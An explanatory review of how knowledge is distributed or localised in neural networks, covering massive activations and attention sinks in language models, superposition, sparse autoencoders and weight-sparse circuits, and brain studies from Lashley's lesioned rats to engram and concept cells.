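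Some of Qin's evidence fits less well with the idea that the critical units have massive activations. Ranking units by activation size should put such units first, but masking the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. Qin and colleagues also deny that their units are merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the activations are small.

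### Why so much depends on a constant

Massive activations have such wide effects because attention in nearly every later layer relies on them. An attention head scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token or on punctuation. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

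Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. These tokens make nearly the same contribution to the attention output at every later token, so the contribution acts as another constant.

Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 1 and each of 100 ordinary tokens a score of −5. Its attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the sink receives 80% and each ordinary token 0.2%. Without the sink, each ordinary token receives 1%, so the head takes in five times as much from tokens it would normally almost ignore. Heads throughout the model are affected in the same way.

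### How massive activations arise, and models that avoid them

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single input dimension of one MLP block controls whether a massive activation appears. In many current models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If one input dimension is large enough to dominate both, doubling it roughly quadruples the product. The block's output is then almost entirely a mixture of a few neurons' value vectors, which already have the shape of a massive activation. The effect appears only when the input dimension is above a threshold (or, in some models, below one). A similar threshold might also explain the jump in perplexity at a factor of 0.3.

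Researchers have also asked whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that sinks consistently appear in layers after the one where massive activations begin. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

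During training, an attention sink may encourage a massive activation to develop, even though the activation produces the sink in the finished model. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so the corrections that training makes for all of them pass back through that one token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) builds on earlier work suggesting that these corrections help create massive activations.

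If models develop massive activations because attention needs a constant, supplying that constant directly should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, giving every attention head an extra key and value not tied to any token. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

Another approach is to add a gate that can reduce a head's output when that output isn't useful. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates eliminated attention sinks when they responded to the model's current internal state, but not when they were fixed or depended only on a token's position or identity. Sinks therefore seem to act as a gate that adapts to the text.

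Other results show that massive activations can shrink without sinks disappearing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small pilot study, found that a gate lowered the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the sink fell by only 17%, within the variation between training runs. The study also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

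A model with smaller activations may still break when a single unit is removed. Every computation could instead depend on the gate or on the extra key and value, and the only way to find out is to delete those parts.

### Storing a fact and being needed for every fact

A language model needs its massive activations much as a computer needs its power supply to open files that are stored elsewhere. A massive activation has almost the same value whether the question is about Paris or Jupiter, so it can't contain the answer to either. Setting it to its average would have erased any particular facts stored in how its value varied, but accuracy barely changed.

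Masking the critical units disrupts arithmetic, programming, factual recall and grammar all at once, which suggests that these abilities depend on something they share. By contrast, deleting a unit that stored a fact should damage that fact and perhaps a few related ones. The core neurons discussed earlier account for about a quarter of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, but that is one kind of judgement.

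Some knowledge can remain usable after the collapse. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so it did not have to write anything. The smaller OLMo-1B fell almost to chance, at 27.0%, so this kind of test doesn't always reveal the knowledge that remains.

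These experiments refute the claim that a large network can lose any small set of units without much harm. In the Hopfield network with random patterns, collapse depends on how many units are missing, but in these models it depends on which ones. The experiments don't show whether a fact is spread over thousands of neurons or held by one, because the model would be unable to state it without its massive activations in either case. An experiment to find where a fact is stored therefore has to preserve these constant activations, for example by setting units to their average instead of zero, and then check whether the loss is limited to that fact.

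## Why one neuron carries many features, and what interpretability can use instead

If a neuron contributes to many unrelated facts, it is hard to check that deleting it harms only one of them. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A feature here is a property of the input that people would recognise, such as "this text is in French". The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network can store more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, so each unit carries part of many features.

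### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each input x is a list of feature values. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it as x′:

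h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, and gives more weight to errors on some features than on others.

When a network had five features to store in two dimensions, it stored more of the features when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

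An idealised pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Let every direction have a squared length of 1.447 and every constant in b be −0.447. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours get 1.447 × 0.31 − 0.447, which is zero, and the other two get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network rebuilds this input exactly, though smaller values come out somewhat too low. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, their directions largely cancel. Their outputs are then zero, while the inactive feature 2 gets an output of 0.447.

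Errors like this occur only when at least two features are active, so overlapping directions are worthwhile only when features are rarely active together. With five independent features, two or more are active 8% of the time at 90% sparsity, 26% at 80% and 81% at 50%.

The units of h have no special role in this network, because rotating all the directions together would leave its output unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level. The table describes the best network at some of those levels.

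| Chance that a feature is active | How the network stored the features |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature per neuron |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with their own neurons, three more sharing two neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features sharing all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Each feature as a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. Deleting a neuron from the network in the last row would therefore damage four features and leave six intact. Deleting one from the network in the first row would erase one feature and leave the others intact.

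Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than a shortage of units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose as a by-product of noise or a training penalty.

Noise can also have the opposite effect. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort binary patterns into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for any other. Networks trained without dropout had an average of 18 such units, compared with 16 at 20% dropout, 21 at 50%, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%.

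Gale and colleagues suggest an explanation for the increase in local codes under dropout. When dropout removes a fifth of the units, a fully distributed code always loses a fifth of its information, while a code that uses one unit loses everything a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The average loss is the same, so the better code depends on whether the network can tolerate a small loss. The increase was clear only at dropout levels above those in common use, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

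### What deletion does to a feature

The effect of deleting a unit depends on how much of the feature's direction lies along that unit. Suppose the direction v has length 1 in a layer of 4,096 units. A unit's share of the feature is the square of its coefficient in v, and the shares add up to 1. If the feature is spread evenly, every coefficient is 1/64 or −1/64, and every share is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. Deleting one unit then lowers the feature's measured strength, v · h, from 1 to 0.9998. If the feature lies along a single unit, deleting that unit lowers the strength from 1 to 0.

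An experimenter can instead remove the feature's own direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

This erases the feature in both cases. But any other feature whose direction overlaps with v also loses a fraction of its strength equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

| Cosine between the two directions | Strength the other feature loses |
|---|---|
| 1/64 (typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions) | 0.02% |
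| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |

A unit with a tiny share of every feature can still matter a great deal in total. If the layer's 4,096 units store 40,960 features, each with a direction of length 1, then the average unit carries ten features' worth of squared length. By this measure, deleting that unit does as much damage as erasing ten features completely, but the loss may be spread over thousands of features, so a test of one fact would miss nearly all of it.

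Deleting more units does not solve the problem for a feature that is spread evenly across a layer. Removing 90% of the feature requires deleting 90% of the units, which leaves little of the layer for anything else. But if five neurons carry most of a feature, deleting those five together can be a fairly specific test of that feature.

Removing a unit can also do more harm than the lost length suggests. In a layer of two units, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so a later layer can tell the two features apart. Removing the second unit turns both directions into (1, 0), so a later layer can no longer tell the features apart, even though each has lost only half its squared length.

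### How many neurons a feature takes in a language model

The effect of deleting a unit depends so much on how widely a feature is spread that researchers have tried to measure the spread directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included a text's language, a word's part of speech, particular compound words and a named person's occupation.

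For each feature, the researchers trained classifiers to detect it from the activations of at most k MLP neurons, using different values of k. If a classifier works well with k = 1, the activation of a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. They scored each classifier by combining precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected). A gap between the two can mean that a neuron responds to something broader or narrower than the feature tested. For example, a neuron that is active on all French text would detect French nouns with high recall but low precision.

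Early layers tended to represent features such as the compound "social security" with combinations of polysemantic neurons, each of which responded to many unrelated phrases. Features of the wider context, such as whether the text is Python code, often seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the sizes of the weights and biases that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied by feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and many did not change.

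These classifiers show how few neurons are enough to detect a feature, which may be fewer than the model uses. If 500 neurons each track the feature closely, a classifier that reads only one of them (k = 1) will still succeed. The result also depends on the choice of examples. A classifier trained to separate politicians' names from random words may have found a neuron for people or for politics, rather than for politicians specifically. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot conclusively show that any neuron is monosemantic.

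Nearly all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were in roughly the same early layers where Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition. The two results seem to conflict, which could be because the models differ, but both could also be true of one model, since an entity cell may respond to much else besides its entity.

### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues describe two basic ways to deal with superposition. One is to train a network that does not use it. A penalty on the activations achieved this in their toy networks, but it also increased their errors. The other is to leave the network unchanged and search after training for the directions that represent features.

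A sparse autoencoder is a tool for this search. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There are usually many more directions than units, but training keeps most of the strengths f at zero for any given token. Each direction d is a candidate feature. An experimenter can delete feature j by subtracting fⱼdⱼ from the model's activations.

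Subtracting a feature's estimated contribution disturbs other features less than removing its whole direction, provided the estimated strengths are right. Suppose two features have unit-length directions v and w with a cosine of 0.5, and the activations are 2v + w. Removing everything along v takes away 2.5v, because part of w also lies along v, and the strength of w falls to 0.75. Subtracting 2v leaves w untouched. But if the autoencoder estimates the first feature's strength at 1.5 instead of 2, a quarter of that feature remains. And if the autoencoder has split one feature between two directions, deleting one leaves the other part in place, much as a spare neuron can mask the loss of another.

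These methods work on models that already exist. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write that Ameisen and colleagues used a related method in 2025 to trace circuits for a variety of behaviours in production language models. They also list several weaknesses of these methods. The circuits Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues' method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. A feature's strength also varies widely, so describing when it is active does not fully explain its behaviour.

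Their main criticism is that such methods replace complicated parts of the model with approximations that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuit may then reflect the approximation as well as the model. Deletion partly addresses this, because the experimenter can subtract the feature from the real model and observe what changes. If the predicted behaviour disappears, the direction affects that behaviour, however the experimenter found it. That doesn't show that the direction is a single feature in the model, because removing half of one feature and half of another could also change behaviour.

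### Models with very few connections

To make models easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many units uses up scarce connections.

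To measure how compact the models' computations were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 while every other node was frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. A node is one MLP neuron, one dimension inside an attention head, or one dimension that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The remaining nodes form a circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them.

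The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test: they deleted the circuit's nodes and kept the rest of the model, and performance on the task fell severely. A circuit that passes both tests is enough for the task, and the rest of the model cannot easily replace it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections in all, most of them outside this circuit, so deleting these components could also affect other behaviour.

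A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to get the depth wrong. Long lists caused this error even in the complete model, and also in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than damage from a deletion, because many explanations could account for the damage.

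In this model, two successive attention layers write almost the same signal about brackets to one dimension of the residual stream. Removing the second layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer adds little information, but calling it "redundant" would be misleading because the model relies on the extra strength it gives the signal.

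Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and took about a day to work out each one. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Freezing the nodes outside a circuit at their average values is also a lenient test of whether the circuit works. In early experiments, circuits that still worked when those nodes took values from other text were much harder to find.

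The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect models of this kind ever to match the most capable ones.

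Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed a single dimension of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. Translating this change into the dense model steeply raised its probability of producing a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

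### Describing what single weights do

A smaller circuit is easier to study, but its parts may still be hard to describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted MLP weights one at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. For example, one weight mattered near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

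They scored each rule by restoring the deleted weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 90%. Restoring it everywhere else instead cuts the increase only to 0.0009, a recovery of 10%. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and 100% minus the second, which is 90% here. A rule passed if it scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

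| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which does not match these results. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The gap between them grew from less than twofold to more than sixfold in the test on ten samples.

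Part of that gap may come from measurement, because few weights in the dense models had a large effect when deleted, and a score that divides by a tiny effect is unreliable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better in comparisons between weights with effects of similar size. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may matter in too many situations for one short rule to describe.

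### Choosing what to delete

Researchers often judge what a neuron does from the texts that activate it most, but superposition makes this unreliable. Elhage and colleagues found that many neurons in one of their toy networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, and they point out that neurons in real language models often look like this.

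The weaker features can still account for most of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for its main feature, which occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and an activation of 1 for ten other features, each of which occurs once in 1,000 tokens. A list of its top examples would show only the main feature, even though the other ten produce about 91% of its total activation. Leavitt and Morcos warn that such pictures or examples also encourage people to assume that a neuron is responsible for a clearly separate part of the network's task. To check this, an experimenter also needs texts that activate the neuron weakly or moderately, and has to measure how deleting the neuron affects the network on those texts.

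A neuron may contribute to a feature even if deleting it does no harm, because the feature may be widely spread or other components may compensate. Deleting neurons in groups can distinguish some of these cases. An experimenter can rank the neurons by their share of the feature and delete them cumulatively in that order. If performance falls sharply after the first five deletions, the feature is fairly concentrated. If it falls no faster than with random deletions, the feature may be too widely spread for this method, and removing the feature's direction is the better test.

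After removing a direction, experimenters also need to test the model on other kinds of text. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together usually had nearly perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together often pointed in opposite directions. If language models arrange features in the same way, removing a feature about French cooking might do little harm to other features common in recipes but more harm to features found only in legal contracts, which an experimenter would miss by testing the model only on recipes.

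A random direction, like a random set of neurons, can be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, it captures on average 0.02% of the squared length of the activations, so removing it will rarely do harm. A fairer control is the direction of an unrelated feature that is about equally active on the same prompts.

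## Memory in brains: lesions, engram cells and concept cells

The idea that knowledge is spread over many units is older than the first artificial networks that could learn. Much of it goes back to the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who spent more than 30 years looking for the engram, the physical trace of a memory in a brain. He removed pieces of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from rats and recorded how well they ran mazes. His lesions did not remove any one particular memory. Neuroscientists can now choose individual cells by their part in a memory, and killing a small set of these cells can remove that memory.

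### Lashley's rats

For *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from rats, then trained them in mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley give the correlation between the share of cortex removed and the errors a rat made while learning as 0.30 for the one-alley maze, 0.65 for three alleys and 0.86 for eight. The hardest maze was 6.5 times as difficult as the easiest for intact rats and 20.6 times as difficult for rats with lesions.

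The location of the damage seemed to matter much less than its size. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes two principles that Lashley drew from this. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action means that performance of a complex function may fall in proportion to the extent of the injury.

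The 1929 experiments used few animals, so Lashley and Wiley ran a larger experiment with 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones. Each rat learned one of four mazes, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and almost all then learned another maze with 8 blind alleys. The rats ran five trials a day until they made ten runs in a row without an error or reached a limit of 100 or 150 trials. The table gives the average number of errors, excluding the first trial.

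| Cortex removed | 4 alleys | 16 alleys | Shared maze (8 alleys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 122 | 33 |
| Under 10% | 33 | 203 | 53 |
| 10–19% | 112 | 1,155 | 143 |
| 20–29% | 260 | 1,119 | 293 |
| 30–39% | 361 | 1,467 | 449 |
| 40–49% | 1,330 | 3,324 | 964 |
| 50% or more | 1,356 | no rats | 950 |

The last two rows cover very few animals. For the shared maze, Lashley and Wiley fitted the curve

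errors = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

where L is the percentage of cortex removed. By this curve, errors double with every further 10 percentage points of damage. Lashley and Wiley found no critical amount of damage at which performance suddenly got worse, although earlier and smaller studies had hinted at one between 15% and 20%.

Individual rats varied widely around these averages. The apparent jump in the 16-alley maze between the second and third rows comes mostly from one rat, which made 6,011 of the 8,087 errors in its group of seven. Without that rat, the group's average would be 346 instead of 1,155. On the shared maze, a rat with 21.3% of its cortex missing made 9 errors, fewer than the average intact rat, while one with 22.5% missing made 695.

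To test whether location matters, Lashley and Wiley picked out rats whose damage lay mainly in one area. Lesions in each group averaged about 16% of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor, touch and visual areas averaged roughly 154, 173 and 156 errors on the shared maze, and rats with damage to the auditory area averaged 92. Each group had only 11 to 14 rats, so the similarity of the first three figures could be due to chance. Given the spread that Lashley and Wiley report, the motor group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 275. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a twofold difference between areas.

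These rats learned the mazes after surgery, so their errors reflect their ability to learn rather than the survival of a memory. Lashley and Wiley recognised this. They found that an operated rat's errors in one maze correlated strongly with its errors in the next (0.84 to 0.92), and concluded that their mazes measured some function common to learning different mazes. Deleting units from a network before training it would therefore be a closer comparison than deleting them afterwards.

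Lashley also tested rats that had learned a task before surgery. The correlation between lesion size and errors afterwards was 0.51 for the eight-alley maze and zero for the one-alley maze. He also used a simpler task, telling light from dark. How much of the visual cortex was damaged was almost uncorrelated with how quickly rats learned this task after the operation (0.08), but rats that had learned it beforehand forgot it roughly in proportion to the damage (0.72). Other parts of the brain could evidently learn the task without having held the original memory.

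*Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) considers two explanations for the effect of lesion size on forgetting. The cells that serve a habit might be scattered widely and evenly, or there might be no specialised cells. Lashley settled on the second and wrote that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue. But the first explains the same result. If 1% of cells, scattered at random, hold a memory, then removing a fifth of the cortex removes about a fifth of those cells, wherever the surgeon cuts.

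Lashley also cut the connections between cortical areas and rarely saw any effect. The most capable rat he had studied had a cut running the length of each hemisphere. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that memories depend on long connections across the cortex, though the cuts left short connections within each area intact.

In his 1950 review, *In Search of the Engram*, Lashley concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001). People often attribute to him the broader claim that memories are spread evenly over the whole cortex. He also concluded that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. The entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes his remark that the evidence sometimes made him feel that learning "is just not possible".

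### What a maze can hide

Rats can find their way by sight, smell, touch and hearing. In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter objected, as Pickett (1952) recounts, that if all the senses contribute about equally, damage to any sensory area will remove about the same amount of useful information, so the areas will seem interchangeable even though each does a different job. Dewey (2007) similarly notes in a textbook that a rat that loses one type of clue still has many others.

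A small calculation shows how much this objection matters. Suppose a rat uses four senses to find its way, and each sense has its own area of cortex, which holds all the memory for that sense's cues. At any turn, each sense has a 30% chance of failing to guide the rat correctly, and the rat goes wrong only if all its remaining senses fail at once.

| Areas left | Chance of a wrong turn |
|---|---|
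| 4 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 30% |

Errors rise by the same factor with each area lost, as in the curve that Lashley and Wiley fitted, and it makes no difference which area is lost first. A completely localised set of memories would therefore show both mass action and equipotentiality.

Lashley replied with evidence that rats that had learned a maze while blind still lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex. The area must therefore have contributed something other than vision. This is a good answer to the simplest form of Hunter's objection, but it doesn't establish equipotentiality, because the visual cortex may have a particular role in navigation that doesn't require working eyes.

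### A patient who could not form new memories

The clearest evidence that the location of brain damage can matter for memory came from a patient known as H.M. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could hold a conversation and recall events from his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still learn some skills. Over three days, he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising.

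H.M.'s memory loss was selective, whereas a lesion that merely reduced the total amount of working tissue should have weakened all kinds of memory together. However, this does not show where his memories were stored. He kept many old ones, so the missing tissue cannot have been their only store, and he mainly lost the ability to form new ones. His case also conflicts less with Lashley's results than it first appears to, since Lashley operated on the cortex, at the brain's surface, and mostly tested the learning of a route or a simple habit.

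H.M.'s memory loss fits the view of Hinton and colleagues that knowledge is distributed within modules but not across all of them. However, his lesion was too large to show how knowledge is arranged inside a module.

### Killing the cells of one memory

To test individual cells, researchers need to know which ones belong to a memory. In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han, Adelaide Yiu, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues solved this problem by influencing in advance which cells would store the memory. They studied the lateral amygdala, a region that mice need to learn that a tone precedes an electric shock. A mouse that has learned this freezes when it hears the tone again.

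Earlier work had shown that neurons with extra CREB, a protein that switches genes on, are more likely than their neighbours to become part of a fear memory. According to Journal of Young Investigators' *CREB Provides Clues in Search for a Memory Trace* (2017), the researchers first raised the level of CREB in a small portion of the neurons and gave those neurons a receptor for diphtheria toxin, which otherwise does little harm to mouse cells. They then trained the mice and injected the toxin, which killed only the neurons with the receptor.

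The mice no longer showed the fear memory. In other mice, the researchers killed a similar portion of neurons in the same region regardless of their role, and the memory survived. This comparison distinguishes the effect of losing particular cells from the effect of losing tissue. If a memory depends on 10% of a region's cells, killing the same number at random would leave about 90% of the memory's cells alive.

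Han and colleagues found that mice could learn the fear again after losing these cells, so the region still worked. Other cells could support new learning but could not restore the lost memory. The same was true of the rats that relearned to tell light from dark.

The extra CREB biased the memory towards the chosen cells, so an ordinary fear memory may be less concentrated than this one. A mouse that fails to freeze might still have part of the memory. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* reports that the loss was robust and persistent and presents this as a sign of permanent erasure, but the loss could also persist if any surviving traces were too weak to affect behaviour.

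Later work gives a reason to take that second possibility seriously. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice shocks in a particular place, then gave them a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The mice showed little fear when they returned to that place, but they froze when the researchers used light to switch on the cells that had been active during training. The memory was still there, but returning to the place no longer triggered it.

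### Switching a memory on

Ryan's group asked the opposite question from Han's, whether activating the right cells is enough to cause recall. They used a technique that Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues had introduced in 2012. The group worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few cells are active at a time. In their mice, any dentate gyrus cell that was active during a chosen period began to make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the animals' food blocked this labelling until the researchers wanted it.

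The mice received shocks in one chamber while the labelling was on. Later, in a different chamber where they had never been shocked, the researchers shone light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre, and the mice froze more than they did with the light off. The light did not increase freezing in mice whose cells had been labelled in a harmless chamber, even when those mice had been shocked somewhere else. The freezing therefore depended on which cells the light activated.

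Activating the labelled cells was enough to trigger recall, but those cells may not contain all of the memory. They send signals to many other regions, including the amygdala, and some of what the mouse remembers may lie in those connections. Similarly, activating an entity cell in a language model does not show whether the facts are stored in that cell or elsewhere.

Neither experiment shows the minimum number of cells needed for recall. Researchers could find it with a cumulative ablation curve, killing 10%, 20% or 50% of a memory's cells in different groups of animals and comparing each group with one that had lost the same number of randomly chosen cells. The result may also depend on when the cells are killed. Douglas Feitosa Tomé and colleagues reported in 2024, from a simulated network and experiments on the dentate gyrus of mice, that some cells drop out of an engram and others join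 it as a memory consolidates. The cells needed for recall on the first day may therefore differ slightly from those needed later.

### Concept cells

Doctors place electrodes in the brains of some patients with epilepsy for several days to find where their seizures begin. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues used these electrodes to record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that H.M. had lost, while patients looked at pictures. They found neurons, now usually called concept cells, that each responded to one person in many different forms.

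*A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects several examples. One neuron responded to seven very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to other blonde women or actresses. Another responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer's voice saying it. Other neurons were less selective. One responded to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa but not to other landmarks, and another responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals.

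Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that these neurons are grandmother cells, based on an estimate that Plaut and McClelland repeat in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. Each familiar object may activate about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which would be some 2 million of the region's around one billion neurons. Each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

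If each object activates 0.2% of neurons, the average neuron responds to 0.2% of the objects a person can recognise. That would be 50 to 150 objects if the person recognises 25,000 to 75,000. The estimate therefore depends on how many objects a person can recognise, which nobody has counted.

A neuron that responds to 100 things can easily look as if it responds to only one. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things, the neuron responds to 100 of them, and the patient sees pictures of 100 of the 20,000 chosen at random. The neuron will respond to none of the pictures 61% of the time, to exactly one 30% of the time, and to two or more 9% of the time. About three quarters of such neurons that respond at all would therefore seem to respond to only one thing. Researchers who find an entity cell by comparing 200 names have the same problem.

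The discovery of concept cells is evidence that many neurons respond to each concept. If only one neuron in a billion stood for each person, such as Jennifer Aniston, a researcher who recorded 100 neurons and showed pictures of 100 people would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any match. This argument rules out a lone grandmother cell but not a large group of identical ones.

### Does a cell stand for one thing?

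In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. His article, *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, reviewed many neurons with highly selective responses and claimed that they fit models with one unit for each word, face or object. He allowed that a person might have many cells for the same grandmother. He also thought a cell could respond weakly to similar things and still code for only one. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue".

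In their reply, Plaut and McClelland first dispute the evidence. Bowers had cited a study that recorded 850 neurons in monkeys and found one that responded strongly to a single face out of 27 and weakly to another. Twenty-seven faces are too few to tell whether that neuron responds to a person or to a feature that many other faces share. Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 things that activate a human concept cell might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the estimate concerns the share of distinct stimuli that activate a cell, which is at least 0.2%. If one person made up that whole share, there could be at most 500 different things to recognise.

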